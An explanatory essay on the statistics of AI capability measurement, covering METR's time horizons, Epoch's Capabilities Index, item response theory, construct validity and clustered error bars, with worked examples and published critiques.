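Many tasks have no usable human times, because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks. The shortage is worst among long tasks, with measured human times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of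 four.

METR then runs each AI system on the same tasks, typically six to eight times per task. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating, and then each run counts as a pass or a fail.

### From success rates to a horizon

Nguyen and Fithian define the estimand in terms of p(t), a system's expected success rate on tasks that take humans time t, averaged over the distribution of tasks that the suite represents and over repeated runs. They assume that p(t) falls steadily as t grows. The q-horizon is the human time at which p(t) = q, so the 50% horizon is the time at which p(t) = 0.5.

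This definition does not mention any particular curve. To estimate p(t), METR fits a logistic curve to each AI system's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

With natural logarithms on the left and t in minutes, a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting p = q and solving for t gives

h(q) = 2^((a − log(q/(1 − q)))/b)

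For a system with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, the odds at q = 0.5 are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At q = 0.8, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((4.2 − 1.386)/0.6) = 2^4.69, or about 26 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
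| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 24% |

If a later system had a = 4.8 and the same b, its 50% horizon would be 2⁸ = 256 minutes. Increasing the log-odds by b therefore doubles the horizon.

The same two numbers determine every horizon, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. The METR author warns that a model could get better at the hard tasks that set its 20% horizon and end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the fitted curve would be flatter. When METR tested alternative curves, some lowered recent models' 50% horizons by as much as 35% or raised their 80% horizons by as much as 100%. Nguyen and Fithian tried a more flexible curve, a spline, and it changed some horizons substantially. But they note that METR fits the curves without using release dates, so the exponential growth in the plot is an empirical finding, which they do not challenge.

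METR also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Weighting every task equally would be a different choice of population, like the one Huang examined on coding leaderboards, but METR reports that doing so changes horizons by less than 10%.

A 50% success rate at a given task length can mean that a system solves half the tasks every time, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a mixture of the two. GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with a particular two-hour task could therefore face odds far from 50%.

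### How METR gets its intervals

METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon with the bootstrap, a method that resamples its own data. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and runs within each chosen task, recalculates the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval.

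METR draws whole families first because a system that solves one task in a family often solves the others. The resampling treats families, tasks and runs as random and holds the human times, the scaffold and the shape of the curve fixed. The interval therefore shows how much the estimate might change with a new set of tasks of the same kind, but leaves out errors in the human times. When ErnestScribbler included those errors, the intervals widened by 14%. METR also resamples separately for each system, although all the systems attempt the same tasks, so comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

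The intervals are widest for the strongest systems, because few tasks are hard enough to show where those systems start to fail. The first version of the suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With 31 such tasks, that limit fell to 2.3 times the estimate. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, near the upper end of the suite's task lengths. When METR altered the model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A logistic curve that drops steeply at long tasks implies almost certain success on very short ones. Occasional failures on very short tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve, and with few long tasks to constrain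 it, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. Leaving out the 15% of the suite that is public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR also estimates that correcting for noise in the human times could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though it is very unsure of that range.

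These are large errors for anyone who wants to know what Opus 4.6 can do, but they matter much less for the long trend. A 12-hour horizon is about 7.7 doublings above GPT-4's, and a horizon of seven hours and 11 minutes is about 6.9 doublings above it. This argument gets weaker as more of the recent models reach the upper limit of the task suite, because the recent end of the trend line then depends on the least reliable points. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

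### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR has to build long tasks and pay people to attempt them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoids this cost by combining results from existing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They predict the score of model m on benchmark k as

score(m, k) = σ(α(k) × (C(m) − D(k))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

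C(m) is the model's capability and D(k) is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α(k) is how sharply scores rise with capability, and it is lower for a benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty. The data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the model-benchmark pairs have no score. Fitting finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared error between predicted and observed scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

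Scores from models tested on several benchmarks put those benchmarks on a common scale. If benchmark P has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, a model X that scores 73% on it has a capability of 1. X also scores 27% on a harder benchmark, Q. If Q also has a slope of 1, its difficulty must be 2. Model Y was tested only on Q, and its score of 50% gives it a capability of 2. The equation then predicts that Y would score 88% on P.

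But one shared model is not enough. X's 27% would fit just as well if Q had a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1.5, and Y's capability would then be 1.5. Scores from a second model on both tests can show which values are right. Ho and colleagues therefore drop any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, and say that their results stay very similar when they vary this rule.

The equation also does not determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty does not change its predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public ECI rescales the numbers to make them easier to read.

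On the paper's capability scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, is at 2.65. Zero on this scale means an expected score of 50% on WinoGrande, not a complete lack of ability. A different choice of zero would change the ratio between the two values, so they don't show that GPT-5 is 66% more capable. Ho and colleagues suggest using the distance between two familiar models as a yardstick instead. By that measure, o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4.

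They also translate the index into time horizons. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 C − 4.58)

It gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The median R² was 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise. This gives some support to the view that one number captures much of the progress, because the two measures come largely from different tests. However, any two quantities that rise over several years of releases will be correlated, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the index can predict which of two models from the same month has the longer horizon.

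Nguyen and Fithian describe a trade-off between METR's approach and Epoch's. METR bases its scale on how long tasks take humans, which makes the result easy to interpret but limits the suite to tasks with a human completion time. Epoch doesn't need human times, so it can combine many kinds of benchmark, but its units are harder to interpret.

### Few models, many of them related

Both approaches draw on item response theory, a family of models that predict whether a system succeeds on an item from the system's ability and the item's difficulty. Psychologists developed it for tests that large numbers of people take. AI researchers often have only a few dozen systems to compare, and many of these are successive versions from the same developer or were trained on similar data.

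A small group of related systems gives a poor estimate of how hard an item is. Suppose that 24 systems of equal ability attempt one item and 12 pass. If their results are independent, the 95% interval for the item's true pass rate runs from about 31% to 69%. But if the systems come from six developers, and each developer's four systems always pass or fail together, there are only six independent results, and the interval runs from about 17% to 83%. Software that assumes all 24 results are independent will still report the narrower interval.

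Relatedness between systems also affects what the ability score means. The simple models assume that, given a system's ability and an item's difficulty, a related system's result on the item doesn't help predict whether the first system will get it right. If several developers train heavily on programming, their systems will improve together on programming items, and the fitted "ability" may partly measure this shared emphasis. A new system with a different training history could then get a misleading score.

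METR answers the first problem well by basing difficulty on how long tasks take humans, instead of inferring it from AI results, and by fitting each system's curve separately. Adding or removing other systems doesn't change a system's horizon, so having few systems doesn't make any one horizon less accurate. METR also found that, with limited data, giving all systems the same slope predicted results on unseen task families better than estimating a slope for each.

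This reply is weaker for the ECI. Epoch fits scores on whole benchmarks, which average over many questions, so it avoids estimating thousands of separate difficulties from a few systems. But after fixing the scale, it still has to estimate 253 parameters from 1,324 scores, about five scores per parameter. The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place because most models score close to zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overstates these benchmarks' difficulty. The error bars in the paper show how far a value can move before the overall fit gets 5% worse. They are not confidence intervals and do not account for related models. Epoch could test how much relatedness matters by leaving out all of one developer's models, refitting the index and checking whether the remaining models' positions change.

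Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. They chose one for simplicity, but it mispredicts some results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than its index score predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better. These differences matter little for measuring how far the whole field has come since 2023, but they are important to someone choosing a model for a particular job.

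### What METR's numbers leave out

METR lists several common misreadings of the time horizon. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long a system can work alone. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The comparison is with a person new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

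A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a company can hand over all its two-hour tasks. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon with its current data. A METR author thinks an estimate would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and that far fewer than 1% of those tasks could contain mistakes. The author adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the work a company can automate, since the remaining failures may take longer to fix.

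The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for using a computer through its screen. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should roughly reflect the hours of work. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require working with others, so it is unclear what a horizon of several months would mean.

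METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

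Data from inside a company also suggest shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Placing each rate at the geometric midpoint of its time range and fitting the type of curve METR uses gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far below METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, an older model. The same calculation with OpenAI's rates for March, 23% and 13%, gives about 50 minutes. Both figures are rough because two points can't test the shape of the curve, and the March figure lies outside the range of the data.

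Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites such data as evidence that METR's horizon greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. A defender of the trend line can accept a much lower level, as long as horizons on real work grow at a similar rate. Naam also disputes that the rates are similar, arguing that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's line predicted. If that holds over a longer period, it will be a more serious problem for the trend line than the difference in level, because no constant factor could then convert METR's horizons into horizons for real work.

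## The case for settling what a score means before its error bars

The dispute over whether METR's time horizons apply to real work is about what a horizon measures, so narrower error bars would not settle it. Some researchers argue that evaluators should settle what a score means first, because an evaluator can define an estimand exactly, estimate it with almost no error, and still have the wrong quantity.

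Suppose a hospital tests a program that screens for a disease found in 1% of its patients. The estimand is accuracy, the share of all the hospital's patients whom the program would classify correctly. On a random sample of 100,000 patients, the program scores 99%, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. But a program that never finds a case, because it labels everyone healthy, would also score 99%.

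Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, also use the example of a rare disease. They note that researchers can choose a better metric there because they agree that the program should find the disease when it is present and avoid false alarms. General-purpose language models have no such agreed purpose. MMLU-Pro, for instance, is meant to test general understanding and reasoning, but one question can require factual recall, language skills and several kinds of reasoning, so when a model's score rises, it is unclear which of these improved.

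Binette and Reiter ask evaluators to state an evaluation's purpose first. Doing so would catch the hospital's mistake, but it helps less with MMLU-Pro, because an evaluator can fully specify the population, metric and aggregation without knowing what "reasoning" refers to.

### Construct validity and reliability

Nguyen and Fithian treat construct validity as a property of the estimand, whereas reliability is the consistency of the measurements. More items, runs or raters can make a score more reliable, but they do not change whether the estimand captures the ability in question.

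Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics well enough to file their taxes or teach their children, not how it scores on a particular maths benchmark. He suggests that combining many benchmarks should reduce the effect of each one's faults. This works for faults that differ between benchmarks, such as wrong answer keys, but it can't remove an influence that all the benchmarks share.

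One such influence is model size. Social scientists have used factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities that would explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. When Kearns did this with results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. An analyst could estimate this factor very precisely and call it general ability while mostly measuring model size.

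### What the same answers mean under different theories

Jo and Wilson argue that every evaluator relies on a theory of capability, an account of how ability produces answers, and that most never state theirs. Reporting an average score implies the simplest such theory, classical test theory, which assumes that items are interchangeable and that errors average zero and are unrelated to ability. Under this theory, a higher score means better average performance on questions like those in the test.

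Under item response theory, items can differ in difficulty and in discrimination, which is how steeply success rises with a system's ability. In Jo and Wilson's notation, the log-odds of success on an item are aθ − b, where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination.

Suppose a test has four questions with b = 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. Model X passes only the first two, and model Y passes only the last two. Both score 50%, so they tie on the average. But X is well ahead on θ, where the values that best fit their answers are 0.86 for X and −0.86 for Y, because the more discriminating questions are better evidence of ability.

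Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills. For example, a maths test might have 50 questions that need only addition and 50 that need only subtraction. An AI model with the required skill answers correctly 90% of the time, because it sometimes slips, and a model without it answers correctly 20% of the time by guessing. A model that can only add and a model that can only subtract will both average 55%, but that average doesn't predict how they will do on a company's calculations. If the calculations require both skills, each model will get 20% of them right. If either skill is enough, because there are two ways to reach the answer, each will get 90% right.

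A further variant lets some skills depend on others, and the choice between the two skill-based theories can change a diagnosis. Jo and Wilson applied four theories to seven small open models on eight tasks, such as finding a rhyme or spotting sarcasm. The models did badly at recommending films. Under the simpler skill theory, the only explanation was weak social reasoning. The other theory also included world knowledge, and weakness there explained much of the failure, so the models' social reasoning scores were markedly higher under that theory.

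Average scores and item-response ability estimates mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model that was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether words belonged to a category got a lower ability score for sarcasm, because those questions were easier. Jo and Wilson drew the map of skills themselves as a demonstration, so the experiment shows that conclusions depend on the theory, but not which theory is right.

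All these theories come from tests for people, and they treat any variation in scores that ability doesn't explain as random error. With language models, some of that variation is systematic. When Jo and Wilson reworded the questions, the small models' accuracy changed by up to 15 points, rising or falling depending on the model and the task. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini generally changed less. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about ability therefore has to assume that the effects of wording cancel out over some range of natural phrasings.

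Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish an "Evaluation Card" with each result. Evaluators would use the card to explain what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, and which conditions they varied or held fixed. Where feasible, they would also check whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory.

### Predicting real outcomes as the final test

Some researchers see no need to settle what a score means when its main use is to help engineers improve models quickly. A simple average is easy to compute and communicate, and they accept some vagueness about what it measures as long as it roughly tracks usefulness. Jo and Wilson do not object to such scores, but note that people reuse them for claims about general progress or safety, where the unstated assumptions matter more.

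A more serious objection is that benchmarks should predict real outcomes, such as failures after deployment, safety incidents or user satisfaction. People who hold this view would choose an uninterpretable score that predicts accidents over an interpretable one that doesn't. Jo and Wilson largely accept this, allowing that performance in use can remain "the ultimate arbiter of success", and argue that a theory of capability helps clarify what a score is predicting.

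This concession seems right, but a record of good predictions covers only the conditions in which someone collected it. A hospital that has compared a benchmark score with diagnostic errors for a year can reasonably use the score for similar models and similar patients. When a developer releases a very different model, the hospital needs some reason to expect the score to still predict errors.

Some evidence also suggests that better theory leads to better prediction. Kearns built a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several abilities, which influence its scores with some measurement error. It predicted results on benchmarks outside the fitted data more accurately than an existing method that extracts abilities without allowing for measurement error. But Kearns tested it only on benchmark scores, so the result does not show that it would predict failures in use.

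### Equal steps on a chart, unequal steps in ability

Even a score that measures the right ability may not be proportional to it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this undermines most claims about how fast AI is improving. Such claims require an interval scale, such as Celsius, on which equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. "Twice as capable" requires a ratio scale, such as Kelvin, which also has a true zero.

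Lewis separates two links. The first connects a test result to what the test measures, such as success at answering maths questions. The second connects what the test measures to what people care about, such as mathematical ability. Loose links are enough to conclude that one model is probably better than another, but both links must be almost exact to say how much better.

Raw benchmark scores aren't proportional to ability. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. The practical value of a higher score also depends on the task. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that matters, whereas for a system that proposes scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be valuable.

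Elo ratings, which come from chess, have more meaningful intervals. A 100-point lead over any opponent means an expected score of about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. But the size of a lead also depends on the contest. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will hire her slightly more often than Bob. An Elo rating based on job offers would give her a large lead with the first employer and a small one with the second, although her productivity is the same.

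The distances between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on the S-shaped logistic curve in its equation. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 88% counts as two units of capability, and going from 88% to 98% counts as almost two more. With a straight line, the second gain would count about a quarter as much as the first (10 points against 38). Epoch's researchers tried a straight line with cut-offs at the ends and it fitted about as well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868, so the data don't determine which curve to use. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since the broad upward trend would remain. He is more worried that the equation gives every benchmark the same shape of curve, apart from its position and steepness. If the shapes could differ freely, the data would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

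Lewis thinks treating time horizons as proportional to ability leads to absurd results, even though they have a true zero and a familiar unit. He cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. The same reasoning applies to any quantity that more than doubles between releases.

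He suggests that the exponential growth comes from how long people take on harder tasks. If the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, steady improvement in AI will appear as exponential growth in the horizon. On METR's tasks, a rise of about six percentage points in the raw score corresponds to one doubling of the horizon.

Models also influence how people design benchmarks. A new benchmark is most useful if it separates the best current systems, so designers aim for the difficulty those systems have reached and the skills they are gaining. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024, many of them about maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, had about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones in Epoch's fit. Developers introduced reasoning models at around the same time, so the index may have shifted towards those models' strengths, which could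 explain part of its apparent acceleration. Lewis acknowledges that the same pattern would appear if the newer benchmarks really were more discriminating and the index had correctly allowed for it.

### What the replies to Lewis change

One commenter answered that even temperature has no obviously correct scale. Cooling something by one degree near absolute zero is much harder than cooling a room by one degree, so the steps on the Kelvin scale are unequal for someone building a quantum computer. The commenter wrote that in practice, scientists and engineers check whether their measurements predict the outcomes they need. This argument weakens Lewis's demand for a single good axis, because the same scale can have equal steps for one purpose and unequal steps for another. A claim about the rate of progress can therefore be meaningful if it specifies the purpose.

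Another commenter objected that the Epoch index and time horizons express the same progress in different units, because a steady rise in log-odds is an exponential rise in odds. Lewis makes the same point in his essay. So the straight line on one chart and the exponential curve on the other do not conflict as evidence about whether progress is explosive.

As an empirical test, a reader suggested refitting the index with other curves, or with only benchmarks older than the model being scored. Lewis expected the acceleration to persist under such tests. He said he wouldn't take that as proof that it was real, but would count its disappearance as much stronger evidence against it. His general argument is therefore hard to refute with data. The narrower claim about benchmark design is easier to test, and if the acceleration did persist on older benchmarks alone, that should be stronger evidence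 for it than he allows.

Lewis prefers economic measures because revenue and unemployment matter in themselves. But that doesn't make their trends safe to extrapolate. A commenter noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. Caruso, whose company Q16 is launching a quarterly assessment of AI capability, avoids a capability scale by reporting a panel's judgment of how close AI is to a defined threshold. He concedes that defining the threshold raises the same question of construct validity.

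Lewis's argument is strongest against claims that AI has become "twice as capable" or that ability itself is growing exponentially. It is much weaker against claims in the measure's own units, such as the claim that time horizons on METR's tasks double every few months. That claim is about those tasks, so it can be true whatever scale "true capability" has.

### Replacing METR's straight line with a curve

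Equal ratios of human time can also be unequal steps on METR's own tasks, and here the data can provide a test. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that each doubling of human time lowers a system's log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a monotone spline, a flexible curve that can bend or flatten but never reverse direction. In their Model 1, the probability p that system j succeeds on a task of human time t satisfies

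log(p/(1 − p)) = a(j) − b × f(log₂ t)

Here a(j) is the system's ability, b is a slope, and f is the spline that converts human time into difficulty for AI. All systems share the same b and f. METR had tried fitting a separate spline to each system, but these did no better than straight lines, probably because each spline had too much freedom for the available data.

Model 2 is an item-response model that treats each task's difficulty as unknown and estimates it from three parts: the difficulty that f predicts from human time, a deviation shared by the task's family, and a deviation specific to the task. It also accounts for the fact that repeated runs on the same task tend to agree.

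Nguyen and Fithian used five-fold cross-validation to compare their models with the shared-slope version of METR's method. They held out each fifth of the task families in turn and predicted its results from the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian used four scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, so if a model predicts 80%, the penalty is 0.04 for a pass and 0.64 for a failure. The log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The other two rules depend only on the time horizons. Near the 50% horizon, the penalty for a failure on a shorter task is about the same as for a success on a longer one. Near the 80% horizon, it is about four times as large. They combined each rule with three weightings (by task, by family, and METR's compromise between the two), which gave 12 scores. Both of their models had better point estimates than the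 baseline on all 12.

The improvement comes mainly from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the revised horizons lie outside METR's published 95% intervals. But for most individual systems, the interval for the improvement includes zero, so the evidence for the new curves comes from pooling the systems. For the strongest systems, all three methods give nearly the same curve.

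### A tenfold rise that means less

The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks there that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

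To illustrate the size of the effect with invented slopes, suppose each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.1 in the flat region and by 0.6 above it. A tenfold rise in human time is 3.32 doublings, so a system with a 3-minute horizon would already pass about 42% of 30-minute tasks and need only eight more percentage points on those tasks to reach a 30-minute horizon. A system with a 30-minute horizon would pass about 12% of five-hour tasks and need 38 more percentage points to reach a five-hour horizon.

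Nguyen and Fithian draw a general lesson for any measure that translates AI ability into an outside unit such as human time. They propose five questions:

1. Are the tasks representative of real ones, so that a system that solves them has the ability in question?
2. Do one number for each system's ability and one for each task's difficulty describe the results well, or would more numbers or a different formula fit significantly better?
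3. Does the outside unit have an objective meaning that stays the same across tasks and captures something of interest, and can researchers measure it well or allow for the errors?
4. Does the unit predict how hard tasks are for AI?
5. Is the relationship between the unit and difficulty the same along the whole scale, so that equal differences between systems have equal meaning, and if not, can researchers allow for this?

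Nguyen and Fithian call the fourth property predictiveness and the fifth comparability. On METR's suite, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so jumps within that range are also hard to compare with jumps elsewhere. They assume that the first three properties hold, which is generous given that METR has measured human times for only a few of its longest tasks.

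One of their results supports the trend line. They plotted the abilities a(j) from Model 2 instead of horizons, because the abilities do not depend on reading human time off the spline. After rescaling with two constants, the abilities almost exactly reproduced METR's plot, with an R² of 0.996, and matched METR's horizons more closely than Model 2's own horizons did. METR's straight-line method may therefore be estimating overall ability on the suite and labelling it in minutes.

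The agreement between the two sets of estimates shows that the flat region barely affects the trend of steady improvement, because each system's estimated ability depends on its results across the whole suite. It can't show that METR chose the right tasks, since both sets come from the same runs. Using METR's numbers to rank systems or follow a trend on these tasks loses little, but interpreting a particular horizon in minutes requires more care, especially for systems from the GPT-4 era.

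Nguyen and Fithian add that the match would have failed if the spline had been further from straight. Researchers may eventually add tasks that take people far longer than 30 hours, and difficulty could rise unusually slowly or quickly across those tasks. A method that assumes a straight line would not reveal this.

### Human time as a guide to difficulty outside software

The answer to the fourth question varies by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. It treated a horizon as meaningless if, for most models, doubling task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's own suite, doubling task length typically multiplies those odds by about 1.8.

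Task length predicted difficulty even better on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, though METR suspects that the longer problems there are also harder in other ways. On GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, the time humans needed seemed to predict difficulty for GPT-4 Turbo but hardly at all for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The relationship was noisy, but it suggests that a measure can lose its meaning as models improve.

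Video length was a poor predictor of whether models could answer questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes. To test whether irrelevant footage explained this, METR used a benchmark that marks the segments needed for each answer. Across 3,000 questions, doubling the relevant footage changed GPT-4o-mini's success rate by −0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 0.3. However, a person can skip through a video and so may need less time than its full length, and METR found no readily available human times for these questions. The results are therefore better evidence against using video length as a unit than against using human time.

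A test on ordinary work is more troubling for the time horizon. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite the study as finding that human time is a weak predictor of AI success on these tasks. The study still found broad and rapid improvement. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

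When success depends only weakly on how long a task takes humans, a modest gain in success rate can produce a very large change in the time horizon. Suppose the success rate on 90-minute tasks rises from 60% to 70%. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, as on METR's suite, the 50% horizon grows by a factor of 1.7, from about 2.4 to 4 hours. If each doubling lowers them by only 0.1, the horizon grows by a factor of about 21, from 25 hours to more than 500. The improvement on the 90-minute tasks is the same in both cases, and most of the factor of 21 comes from extrapolating a nearly flat line. In fields where longer tasks are barely harder for AI, METR suggests that a plain success rate may be more informative.

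## Do the tasks and repeated runs support a wider claim?

Evaluators test AI systems on a limited set of tasks and usually want to draw conclusions about other tasks, whether they report success rates or time horizons. The three camps disagree about when this is justified. The dispute is partly statistical, because there are often far fewer independent pieces of evidence than results.

### Related questions count for less than their number

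Current practice for putting error bars on AI benchmarks comes largely from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which brought in methods that social scientists already used. Software has since made these methods easier to apply. *evalci* (2026) presents a library based on Miller's paper and notes that every routine in the library is decades old.

Miller points out that many benchmarks ask questions in groups. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads a passage will probably get more than one of them wrong. The usual standard error treats every question as independent. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for questions in the same group:

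SE²(clustered) = SE²(usual) + (1/n²) × Σ (s(i) − mean)(s(j) − mean)

Here n is the number of questions, s(i) is the score on question i, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. A product is positive when the model scores above its average on both questions or below it on both.

Suppose a test has 50 passages with two questions each, and a model gets both questions right on 25 passages and both wrong on the other 25. Its score is 50%, and the usual standard error is 0.5/√100, or 0.050. All 100 products are 0.25, so the extra term is 25/10,000 = 0.0025, and the clustered standard error is √(0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.071. This equals the standard error for 50 independent questions, because the second question on each passage added no information.

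Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
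| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (maths) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much evidence. MGSM consists of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. If questions come in groups of m, and any two scores in a group have correlation r, then n questions are worth n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. MGSM's 2,500 questions are worth about 700 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. If further languages behaved like the first ten, the same 250 problems would be worth at most about 900 independent questions, however many languages they were translated into.

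An evaluator needs the correction for grouped questions only if she is making claims about passages or problems outside the benchmark, because the benchmark's own groups are fixed. To make such claims, she has to know what the groups are. METR treats task families as the groups and resamples them whole, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions because it tests several paraphrases of each one.

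### Two models on the same questions

Comparing two models on the same questions has the opposite effect on the error, because any difficulty that the models share cancels in the difference. Miller's formula for the paired standard error is

SE²(A − B) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation

where the correlation is between the two models' scores question by question. With grouped questions, the evaluator applies the clustered formula to the differences in score.

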